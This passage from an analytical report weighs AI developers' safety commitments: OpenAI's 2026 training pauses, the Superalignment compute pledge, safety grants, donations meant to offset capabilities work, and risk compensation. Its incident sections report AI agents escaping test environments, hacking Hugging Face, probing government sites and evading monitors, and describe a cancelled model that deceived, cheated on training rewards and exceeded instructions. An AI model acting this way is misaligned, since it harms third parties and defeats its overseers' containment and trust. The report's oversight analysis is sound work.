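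The pause was also partial, as Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, four weeks after the warning about the model's capabilities, and confirmed that it was the company's first Critical model.

### Did the framework cause it?

OpenAI gives much of the credit to its framework and principles. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required the company to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. When OpenAI announced the two-week pause, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

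This account fits the August 7 measures well, since OpenAI took them within a day of its finding and applied them to the model in question. But OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements, and some Astra training continued. This partial pause complied with the rule only if those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, which outsiders can't easily check. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on August 18 it was still planning the update.

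The rule explains the two-week pause less well. It did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated only High, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists delays to training runs among the company's responses to the hack. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July. If that is right, the halt began before OpenAI had any reason to apply the Critical rule. OpenAI's announcement gives no start date, but the company could easily settle the point by publishing one.

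Anthropic is a comparison case, like the Indian wind farms built without credits, because in February it had withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally. Yet Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it too paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents involving its own agents. This suggests that a serious accident can be enough to make a developer stop, with or without a rule. But this is only one comparison, and Anthropic may have felt pressure to match OpenAI.

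The missed warnings also suggest that the accident prompted the pause. If OpenAI had been generally cautious, it would probably have stopped at least some tests after the discoveries of late May and June 27. Instead, it waited until its agents had harmed another company. But OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July 5 outage did not know about the message board, even though responders had identified it a week earlier. So the warnings may not have reached leaders, rather than leaders being unwilling to act on them. Messages between the internal team and its managers would show which happened. If managers understood the warnings and kept the tests running, the later pause deserves much less credit.

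Public pressure is harder to separate from the accident, because OpenAI's disclosure drew attention to the accident and increased the pressure at the same time. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more details, and the Senate later opened an investigation. The timing of the September pause also looks suspicious, because OpenAI announced it five days after the escape but only hours after disclosing that its agents had misbehaved on government websites. But OpenAI had already paused a pre-release model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. It described that pause the day before it admitted its role in the hack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). So OpenAI was willing to stop at least one model before the public outcry.

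The law probably did not force the pause. California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose section on safeguards does not repeat the instruction to halt. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The pause therefore probably passes the regulatory surplus test, but for the same reason OpenAI probably would not have been fined for ignoring its own rule.

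OpenAI also had practical reasons to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters, and any company would want to fix that problem before running more of them. A model that earns rewards by cheating in training also learns to cheat, which makes it a worse product. But OpenAI held back the largest training run to gather evidence of alignment, and these motives would justify that less readily than they would justify repairing the test environment.

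OpenAI's reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest to identify. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The framework may have been the reason, since it requires protection against misaligned models at the Critical level. But few customers want an assistant that deceives them, and OpenAI still had a new model to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. It did give up a model that it expected to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

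On this evidence, the accident was probably the main cause of the two-week pause, and the framework probably caused the restrictions on Astra. The Safety Advisory Group's records could confirm this by showing what it recommended and when. A clearer test would come if a model reached Critical in biology or self-improvement without any accident or headlines. If OpenAI then halted work on that model, the framework's rule would be the most likely reason.

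### Whether the risk was removed or postponed

Releasing the same model a month later only postpones its risk, so the lasting benefit of the pause depends on what OpenAI did with the time. It isolated its test environments, extended its monitoring and changed how it trains models to behave.

The escape on September 20 was an early test of these changes. A research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took 11 days to detect its agents' activity, but containment failed again. The automatic shutdown did not work, and the run went on for another two and a half hours.

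OpenAI abandoned that training run and planned a new one with better alignment training. By October 23 it had resumed frontier training in environments without internet access, as described in its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It expects to have to pause again as new problems emerge.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But Astra is also better at hacking, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. If a model misbehaves half as often but does twice as much damage each time, the expected harm is unchanged. Nobody has measured the damage per incident, so the extra capability may have offset the safety gain, as in Trammell's model of risk compensation.

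Cancelling GPT-6.1 kept a less trustworthy model from the public, but it did not stop OpenAI from selling more autonomous products. A day later, the company updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra.

Jackson thinks OpenAI should get "a fair bit of credit" for the cancellation but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and they are also rewriting the framework.

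## Pledges of money and computing power for safety research

A pledge of money or computing power should be easier to check than a safety framework if the accounts are published, because anyone can then count the dollars and chips. The companies and foundations that make these pledges often don't publish the accounts, and in the best-known case nobody had agreed on what to count.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

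In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company would devote to the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models.)

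The team lasted ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to 20%. It received a much smaller amount through the company's regular quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its requests for more. One of the people cited said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth.

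Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining staff of about 25. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), a former member, later told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike and Saunders gave similar accounts under their own names. Neither gave a percentage, which only OpenAI could supply. The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said it got worse after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly fired chief executive Sam Altman, but another said it had existed from the start. A shortage that began with the boardroom dispute would mean the pledge failed the permanence test, while one that existed from the start would mean OpenAI was over-crediting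 itself from the day of the announcement.

OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and said the company would focus on testing the models it was building. OpenAI moved the team's researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes defended the change in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but granted that critics had good reason to be skeptical.

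In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office that summer, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would keep the promise. They asked what steps it was taking or, if it did not plan to keep the promise, what percentage it was actually spending. OpenAI answered that it was keeping the promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It did not say what percentage it was spending, but added that the 20% had always been meant for safety work across the whole company. Altman repeated this in a post that NDTV (2024) reproduced.

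OpenAI wrote in its 2023 announcement that "many teams" would contribute, which partly supports its position. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, not for AI safety in general, and it described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on making products like ChatGPT safer. If the pledge covers all safety work, that existing work counts toward it. Suppose the pledge was worth 20 units of compute and OpenAI was going to use 15 on the safety of its current products anyway. Keeping the promise would add as many as 20 units if only superintelligence research counts, but 5 if all safety work does.

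The pledge probably achieved something. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully supervised a stronger one. The announcement was also a job advertisement, and the promised compute may have attracted researchers who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. But some of the team came from OpenAI's previous alignment team, so the pledge did not add all 25 or so of its members to OpenAI's alignment staff.

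### How a fixed amount shrinks

OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would not grow as the company acquired more. Bloomberg's report on the letter omitted this limit and described the pledge as 20% of the company's computing resources.

In a hypothetical example, OpenAI has secured 100 units of compute, so it must give 20 to safety research, and it gives 5 a year. Its total use starts at 50 units a year and doubles annually.

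| Year | Total compute used | Paid under the pledge | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 3 | 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 400 | 5 | 1.25% |
| All four | 750 | 20 | 2.7% |

In this example, OpenAI keeps its pledge, but safety research gets under 3% of the compute. A pledge of 5% of the compute it used each year would have provided 37.5 units, almost twice as much as the 20% pledge.

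OpenAI's total computing capacity has grown enormously. In a letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed its commitments to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, $300 billion from Oracle, and at least 10 gigawatts of capacity from the chipmaker Nvidia. The four years of the pledge end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep its promise literally by providing all the compute in the final months. That would take a much smaller share of its capacity than it would have in 2023, and the researchers would have gone without the compute for most of the period.

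### Money for outside researchers

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Some of its more than $10 million came from charities and the philanthropists Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, so the companies can't count the full amount as their own contribution. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* calls the fund an important part of keeping the companies' White House promise to help outsiders find flaws in their models.

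The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the second, 11 projects received more than $5 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The forum announced these grants in December 2025, about a year after asking for proposals, and still had money left over.

The British government's AI Security Institute runs a larger program called the Alignment Project. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By the time it announced its first 60 grants in 2026, the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, or $7.5 million.

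The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made a far larger pledge of $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with the risks of AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. The foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, of which $40.5 million went to 208 community groups, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. That left almost nothing for safety research that year, though the foundation had taken its current form only in October.

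Spending rose quickly in 2026. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) promised at least $1 billion over the following year for work on diseases, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. By December, the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. At that pace, it would need almost 17 years to approve the pledged $25 billion, and longer if the grants for jobs and communities don't count toward it.

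It is hard to tell how much of this pays for research on making AI models safe. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who heads the foundation's AI resilience work, wrote in 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. But the program, as he describes it in *Resilience in the age of AI*, also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. If the four areas got equal shares, model safety would receive about $33 million. By comparison, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for health datasets alone.

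| Pledge | Amount promised | Known to be paid or awarded | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment compute | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | Far less, according to Kahn's sources | July 2023 to July 2027 |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | More than $5 million in the second round, plus an earlier round | From October 2023, no end date |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | First 60 grants awarded | From July 2025 |
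| OpenAI Foundation, diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion | Part of the several hundred million dollars paid in 2026 | No deadline |

Adding up these announcements would count some dollars two or three times. Taylor's $1 billion includes early spending toward the $25 billion, and another $50 million that the foundation promised to community groups in 2026 is part of the $1 billion.

Funders can avoid this confusion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) divides $34.3 million in recommended grants by payment status. About $6 million had already been paid, $18 million was awaiting payment, and nearly $10 million depended on other donors also giving.

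### What a small ratio shows

Most of these amounts are tiny compared with what the industry spends on building AI. When the AI Safety Fund was six months old, Microsoft alone had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, roughly 1,300 times the fund's size. OpenAI's commitment to Oracle is 40,000 times its gift to the Alignment Project, though the Oracle deal buys computing over several years and the gift is a single grant. The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, almost all of it in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, according to the tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The $130 million for AI resilience is less than 0.1% of that.

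Ratios like these are decent evidence that outside safety research is a low priority for the companies. But they leave out the safety work companies do themselves, and they are a poor measure of the research's value. A data center costs billions of dollars, while a mathematician working on alignment mainly needs a salary. If research funded by a $500,000 grant uncovers a flaw in a safeguard that several developers use, and they fix it, the grant may reduce risk more than a large internal budget spent on routine testing. Spending on carbon credits was also small compared with capital investment, and that ratio could not show whether the credits represented real emissions cuts.

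The ratio matters more to whether pledges replace real risk reduction. If lawmakers take a $7.5 million gift as a sign that the company can regulate itself, that belief is worth far more to the company than the gift cost.

### When a grant adds nothing

Suppose a company gives $500,000 to a project that a charity was about to fund. The charity can then spend its own $500,000 on its next choice. In that case, the company's gift has added the second project, which the charity considered less promising, rather than the one the company announced. If the charity has nothing else worth funding, the gift funds no additional work.

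A long queue of good proposals makes this less of a problem. The AI Safety Fund chose its 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, so there was probably good work that nobody was funding, though some of the rejected proposals may have been weak or found money elsewhere. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project does fairly well in this respect. Business Today (2026) quotes the company as saying that it would not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects, only pay for more of those that had already passed review. The £5.6 million gift would pay for about 12 projects at £450,000 each. But several other funders joined at the same time, and one of them might have given more if OpenAI had given nothing.

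Matching grants are meant to solve the problem by paying only if other donors contribute. They can bring in new money, but they can also divert money those donors would have given to other safety work.

A grant also adds less research when the money comes out of an existing safety budget. If a company spends $50 million a year on its own alignment research, then gives $10 million to universities and cuts its own spending to $40 million, the total is still $50 million. The universities may use the money better, but the company can't claim to have funded $10 million of extra research. To check, an outsider would need the company's safety spending before and after the gift, calculated the same way. OpenAI's broader reading of the 20% pledge shows how easily a company can change the calculation.

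Better AI models might also have produced the same improvement without the grant, a problem Ren and colleagues identified in their 2024 paper on safetywashing. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then measured how strongly that score correlated with results on safety benchmarks across models. The correlation was strong for a popular test of truthfulness. On a test of hazardous knowledge, such as facts useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to get worse safety scores.

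A funder could use this method to estimate what a grant added. Suppose a model's safety score rises from 60 to 75 with a new training technique. If earlier models suggest that the model's extra capability would have raised the score by 12 points anyway, at most 3 of the 15 points are due to the technique, an achievement ratio of 20%. This may give safety research too little credit, because the developers of the most capable models may also do the most safety training, in which case some of the 12 points come from earlier safety research.

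The models in that study are more than two years old, and newer models don't always get safer as they get more capable, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was deceptive. A grant for detecting deception therefore seems more likely to be additional than one for making models answer more truthfully on a standard test. But this is evidence from only one model, and researchers would need to repeat the 2024 study on current models to know which safety problems still shrink as capability grows.

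### The case for paying outsiders

Supporters of this funding argue that it pays for work companies would otherwise neglect. OpenAI says outside researchers should pursue ideas unlike its own, because nobody knows which approaches to alignment will last. The Alignment Project funds work in fields such as cryptography, game theory and computational complexity theory, usually with £50,000 to £1 million per project. Little of that work is likely to improve a company's chatbot within a year, so companies have a weak commercial reason to pay for it, which makes the grants more likely to be additional.

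Grants can also give outsiders access they would otherwise lack. The Alignment Project offers some researchers money, computing power and help from experts. The AI Safety Fund at first would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. That rule would have excluded research on the unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

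The best example of what outside money can buy is the investigation of that breach by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Because of the grant, an organization with experienced staff already existed when OpenAI's agents got loose. It would have been hard to set one up in a few weeks. OpenAI presumably still had to provide the records. The example supports independent funding more than company funding, since the money did not come from an AI developer.

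That independence may not last. Stan writes that the field's next wave of funding depends on two AI companies going public, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth already consists almost entirely of its stake in OpenAI. If AI companies' shares fall, the budgets of the people who investigate those companies may fall too.

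## Donations meant to cancel out work on AI capabilities

Several people on AI safety forums have proposed that anyone who helps make AI more powerful should donate to safety work to make up for it. The donor accepts that her job adds risk, puts a price on that risk, and pays somebody else to remove the same amount. Companies, by contrast, rarely claim that their research grants balance the risks of their products.

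### What an offset would cost

One forum post estimates how much an AI researcher would have to donate to offset their work. It starts from a 2017 estimate by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that an extra $10 million could remove 1% of the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). At that rate, $1 billion would remove all of it. The post divides this among the world's 20,000 AI researchers and arrives at $45,000 each, though the division gives $50,000. If a safety researcher costs $100,000 a year, donations from two capabilities researchers would pay for one.

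The post treats this as a yearly charge, which is a mistake unless each year of AI research creates as much new risk as $1 billion removes. Otherwise the researchers only need to pay once. The starting estimate is also hard to believe today, because at the same rate the $36 million grant to Redwood Research would have removed 3.6% of all existential risk from AI.

The first $10 million probably achieves more than the hundredth. Suppose each $10 million removes 1% of the remaining risk. The first $1 billion then removes 63% of the risk, and removing 99% costs about $4.6 billion, or $229,000 per researcher, though no amount removes all of it. Another suggestion on the forums is that risk falls by 5% to 10% each time the total amount of safety research doubles. If the figure is 10% and the world has spent $100 million so far, halving the risk would cost another $9.5 billion, or $473,000 per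 researcher, compared with $25,000 under the post's original assumption.

Diminishing returns matter less to a donor who acts alone. She only has to remove her own 20,000th of the risk, and she can fund the best projects first, so she still pays about $50,000. If each $10 million removes 1% of the remaining risk, the same share costs $100,000 once half the risk is gone and $500,000 once nine-tenths is gone. The price therefore depends on whether she assumes her colleagues will pay too.

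It also depends on how people divide the responsibility. Only the first row below comes from the post.

| Who is responsible | Price per researcher |
|---|---|
| 20,000 researchers, equally | $50,000 |
| Researchers for half, and executives, investors and customers for the rest | $25,000 |
| Only 2,000 researchers at the leading developers | $500,000 |
| 20,000 researchers, each only for the 10% of her work that a replacement would not have done | $5,000 |

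Philosophers have made the same kind of calculation for the climate. Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, multiplies the total harm from emissions during a person's lifetime by that person's share of them. With about 540 million deaths over 1,000 years and a share of one two-billionth, the result is roughly a quarter of a death. This works because a ton of carbon dioxide is equally likely to do harm whoever emits it. AI researchers' contributions vary much more, since one who halves the cost of training a model adds far more capability than one who cleans up the billing software.

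A company can usually replace an employee, which makes the last row of the table the most tempting for her. Cullity thinks the stronger argument for offsetting rests on the harm that emitters do together and on each person's part in it. By similar reasoning, a researcher would still owe something for taking part in capabilities work, even if she is replaceable.

In a later discussion about pledges for AI company employees, one participant asked what percentage of salary an employee would have to donate to bring their net impact to zero, offering figures from 1% to 200%. Someone guessed about 100%, with wide variation. In their view, a unit of safety does perhaps 20 times as much good as a unit of capability does harm, but safety is so hard to buy with money that most of this advantage disappears. The first participant thought that spending on capabilities exceeded spending on safety by about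 1,000 to 1, and that a universal 10% pledge might reduce the ratio to 10 to 1. That holds only if all capabilities spending goes to salaries. If salaries are a tenth of it and the rest goes to costs like chips and electricity, the pledge would reduce the ratio to about 90 to 1.

### Objections to paying

The most common objection is that nobody can measure the quantities. Hazem (2026), in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, reported the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 0.75%, when it was actually 25%. Hazem later warned that other numbers in the post were probably wrong too. This error wouldn't change the $50,000 price, which depends on the cost of removing a share of the risk, not on the size of the risk. But that cost is at least as uncertain.

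A donor who wants to be confident that she has offset her work has to pay more. *Offsetting is more expensive than it's assumed* suggests funding several programs, for example three that each have an 80% chance of success. If any one of them would be enough and their chances are independent, there is a 99.2% chance that at least one succeeds, though funding all three costs three times as much. But if she sees more than a 1% chance that this kind of donation makes things worse, she can't be 99% confident of having offset anything, however much she pays.

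The same mistaken belief may also make both the job and the donation harmful. Suppose an employee joined an AI company because she believes careful people inside the industry can make AI safe, and she gives to organizations that share this belief. If she is wrong, both her work and her gift may do harm. One critic in the pledge discussion called this doubling down and recommended choosing recipients that specifically hedge against harm from the donor's own work. For this employee, that might mean a group campaigning to slow AI down. Another critic noted that a promise to support "safety causes" could cover almost anything, including work that speeds up capabilities.

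Other participants objected to paying to offset such a harm at all. One asked what would happen if the law let people offset murder, and another said nothing could offset creating something that could end the world. The proposer replied that societies already charge for pollution, noise and gambling, and that very few people consider capabilities work comparable to murder. Both sides seem partly right. A charge on pollution is acceptable partly because the government limits how much harm anyone can pay to do, and no such limit exists for capabilities work.

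Offsets might also give people license to behave worse, though the evidence for this from household electricity bills was weak. For an AI researcher, the bigger danger is probably that she stays in a job she would otherwise have left, rather than that she works harder on capabilities after donating. If she believes her donations do a lot of good, she has a reason to keep earning the money and to avoid annoying her employer. One commenter therefore suggested giving everything above about $100,000 a year to an ineffective charity, so that the extra salary offers neither a financial nor a moral reward.

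Bailey, in *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, describes a less wasteful promise. While considering a job on Google DeepMind's safety team, Bailey promised several friends and relatives to donate all the extra pay from such a job. If the company paid $400,000 and the alternative paid $150,000, Bailey would give away $250,000. Almost immediately, the job became much less attractive, even though Bailey had no offer and had not previously noticed caring about the money. This is one person's account of one decision, but it shows how a promise to donate can reduce risk without anyone measuring an offset, because the promise affects the choice of job before the work begins.

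### Whether people end up as safe as before

Even if the numbers could be made to balance, a moral question would remain. Barry and Cullity (2021), in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, ask when a person can make a risky act permissible by also reducing risk by the same amount. They answer that it depends on how the person reduces the risk.

In Barry and Cullity's main example, Meg goes out on a river in a motorboat that leaks a toxin, endangering people downstream, but she also runs a machine that extracts the same amount. Nobody is more likely to be harmed than if she had stayed at home. In their reply to a critic, they add Greg, who leaks the same toxin but runs his extractor in a different river. He makes one group safer and another less safe, and it's hard to see how he could justify this to the second group.

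Extinction threatens everyone, so an AI donor who reduces that risk can be like Meg, protecting the same people her work endangers. For smaller harms, she is often like Greg. If her model helps criminals empty people's bank accounts, a gift to research on preventing biological attacks does nothing for the victims.

Timing can create the same problem, because a late offset protects people other than those the original act endangered. Barry and Cullity accept that carbon offsets usually lag behind emissions, but calculate that a one-year lag leaves only about a thousandth of the expected harm, since the emissions would otherwise do damage for more than 1,000 years. By one estimate, a lifetime of emissions causes an expected loss of six months of life, which timely offsetting would cut to four hours. AI models have much shorter lifespans. If a model is dangerous for five years, and the research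 a donor funds takes three years to produce a safeguard, people are unprotected for three of those five years.

Barry and Cullity also distinguish between removing a toxin and paying somebody else not to release it. Suppose your neighbor Ned is about to take his leaky boat out, and you pay him to stay home, then take out your own leaky boat. The river is no dirtier than it would have been, but they think you have still wrongly endangered the people downstream, because stopping Ned's wrong doesn't entitle you to commit it yourself. They would also give you no credit for extracting toxin that the people downstream had already paid you to extract, which resembles the regulatory surplus rule for carbon credits.

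Most technical safety donations resemble paying Ned, because they help other developers release less dangerous systems. Donations for defenses that work regardless of who causes the danger, such as early detection of new diseases, are more like the extractor. If Barry and Cullity are right, a donor could remove as much risk as her work adds and still act wrongly, because she removed it by making someone else's model safer.

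Berkey finds this too strict in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* Suppose you could spend $100 on either running an extractor or keeping Ned at home. The people downstream are equally safe either way, so if the extractor makes your trip permissible, it seems odd that paying Ned would not. But Berkey agrees with Barry and Cullity when no extractor exists. In that case, nobody may go boating, and Ned's bad intentions don't justify taking his place. Berkey's view probably doesn't help someone building the most advanced AI, because nobody knows how to remove as much extinction risk as such a system might add. It also counts against the common defense that somebody less careful would otherwise build it.

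Philosophers still disagree about the simpler case of carbon. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) argues that emitting and offsetting is never equivalent to not emitting, and that the net result isn't all that matters anyway. Elson, in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, accepts that offsets probably move harm from some people to others, but thinks that shifting harm is unavoidable and need not be unjust. Other philosophers raise the murder objection, arguing that a theory that lets people offset harm to one group by helping another must either permit the worst crimes if the offset is large enough or draw an implausibly sharp line between harms that can be offset and harms that can't.

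Barry and Cullity's approach handles murder well, since saving a stranger does not improve the victim's prospects. Its implications are less clear when a donation really does cancel a risk of extinction for everyone. But they judge risk by the probabilities that the available evidence supports, so a donor could not rely on a hopeful guess that her gift balances her work.

### When more safety work means more risk

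All of this assumes that paying for safety research reduces risk. In the model from *Notes on risk compensation*, a developer may cancel out that reduction by building a more powerful system, and the formulas show when this happens.

Let *S* stand for the amount of safety work and *C* for the level of capability the developer chooses. The chance of survival is:

*P = e^(−C/S)*

More capability lowers the chance of survival, and more safety work raises it if capability stays the same. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer and survival is worth *C + k*, where *k* is the value of life without AI. The developer picks the level of capability that maximizes the chance of survival times the value of survival.

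An extra unit of capability raises the value of survival by a proportion of 1/(*C + k*) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1/*S*. The developer adds capability until the two are equal, which happens when *C = S − k*. If *S* is smaller than *k*, it builds nothing. The table uses illustrative numbers to show the effect of outsiders doubling the amount of safety work from 2 to 4.

| Developer's view of life without AI | Capability chosen | Chance of survival |
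|---|---|---|
| Worse than catastrophe (*k* = −1) | Rises from 3 to 5 | Rises from 22% to 29% |
| As bad as catastrophe (*k* = 0) | Rises from 2 to 4 | Stays at 37% |
| Better than catastrophe (*k* = 1) | Rises from 1 to 3 | Falls from 61% to 47% |
| Better than catastrophe (*k* = 1), with capability capped at 1 | Stays at 1 | Rises from 61% to 78% |

In the third row, the developer's choice raises its own expected payoff from 1.21 to 1.89, because it values the extra capability more than the lost safety. But for somebody who values the world without AI at 10 instead of 1, the expected payoff falls from 6.7 to 6.1. Safety work can therefore benefit a developer while harming people who have more to lose.

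The bad result depends on two assumptions. The developer must prefer life without AI to a catastrophe, which nearly everyone does. It must also be holding back a lot of capability that it could add when the danger falls. Trammell illustrates this with heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol, partly because its dangers put most people off. If heroin were only as harmful as alcohol, so many more people might use it that total deaths would rise.

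A commenter on the post doubted that AI developers were holding back much, in which case safety work would reduce risk without speeding them up. Trammell thought this was probably right at the time but might change as systems became more dangerous. Judging by OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's training delay, developers had started to hold back more by late 2026. If research had solved the problems behind those decisions earlier, both companies could probably have moved faster.

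They might still have kept some of the benefit. Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most cases, because studies usually find that safety measures help. Developers also take time to respond, and people are safer in the meantime. But the model covers only one developer, and Trammell notes that compensation seems to be a bigger worry in a race. NASCAR drivers, for whom a little extra speed can win the race, appear to compensate more than ordinary motorists.

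Over-crediting makes the problem worse. Suppose the developer in the third row has *S* at 2 and capability at 1. A donor funds a project that achieves nothing, but its reported results convince the developer that *S* has doubled. The developer raises capability to 3 while the real *S* is still 2, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 22%. It would have fallen less if the project had worked, and would have stayed at 61% if the developer had not believed the results.

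### The dispute over safety research

Safety research can also directly make AI more capable. *When is AI safety research harmful* argues that research that gets AI to do what people want also makes it more useful, so companies are more likely to deploy it. If making AI safe is very hard, companies will deploy some systems they wrongly think are safe. The danger is smaller if failures appear gradually, because people can respond to the early ones. Highly theoretical research is also a better use of donations, since it is less likely to happen without a donor.

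The example critics cite most is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop and which critics believe sped up the race to build AI. Defenders reply that nobody can align a system without learning how it works, so a researcher who refuses to contribute anything to capabilities will contribute little to alignment either. Both claims can be true, and the example is evidence that a donor can't rely on the word "safety" to judge what her money will do, but it doesn't show that the technique did more harm than good.

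*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the probability of an AI catastrophe) recommends spending more on lobbying and policy, if possible without cutting research. It describes a world in which regulators enforce safety checks and developers that fail them have to slow down. This resembles the table's fourth row, where a limit on capability stops the developer from using up the safety gain.

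*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* also favors policy work, partly on the grounds that people put less effort into safety when accidents become rarer. A donation that prevents a small accident may therefore only replace safety work that the accident would have prompted. The post suggests that companies should hold back some methods of controlling AI until AI could take over if they weren't used, so that earlier failures remain visible.

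This plan would be dangerous because somebody would have to recognize the right moment to switch the controls on. The accident that served as the warning would also harm whoever happened to be in its way. Those people would be like the residents on Greg's first river, whose risk goes up so that others will be safer.

The main reply to these arguments is that they have an implausible implication. If safety research is harmful because it makes developers bolder or more trusted, then it would be better for AI companies to spend less on safety too. One commenter in a debate about safety jobs at AI companies couldn't rule this out but wanted much stronger arguments before taking it seriously. The risk compensation model does have this implication, because *S* has the same effect whoever pays for it. A critic of the companies accepted a similar conclusion, arguing that their safety teams mainly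 make them look safe, and that only restricting the development and use of AI would help.

The reply is a persuasive answer to a general argument for less safety work. Few people would say that OpenAI was right to leave its monitors off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But the reply doesn't refute the model, which gives a reason against extra safety spending only when the developer can respond by increasing capability. If a binding limit prevents that, safety spending by companies and donors reduces risk as it normally would.

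A donor who finds the model plausible therefore has reason to fund work on such limits, including ways to verify that countries are obeying a treaty. These donations aren't a sure offset either, because, as the equilibrium post concedes, technology companies would probably respond to more advocacy by spending more on lobbying.

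## Safety audits chosen or paid for by the audited company

Any limit on AI development needs someone to check that developers obey it. For now, outside evaluators whom the developers choose to let in do most of this checking. Carbon markets have a similar arrangement, and their auditors approved many worthless credits. But we can't tell from those failures whether the auditors' incentives or the rules they applied were to blame. A field experiment in India changed auditors' incentives while keeping the rules the same.

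### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires a yearly environmental audit of factories with a high potential to pollute. Under the old system, a factory chose its own auditor from certified firms, agreed on a fee and paid it. The auditor measured the factory's pollution, and the report went to the state regulator, which could order the factory to close. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the factory's business to a more lenient auditor.

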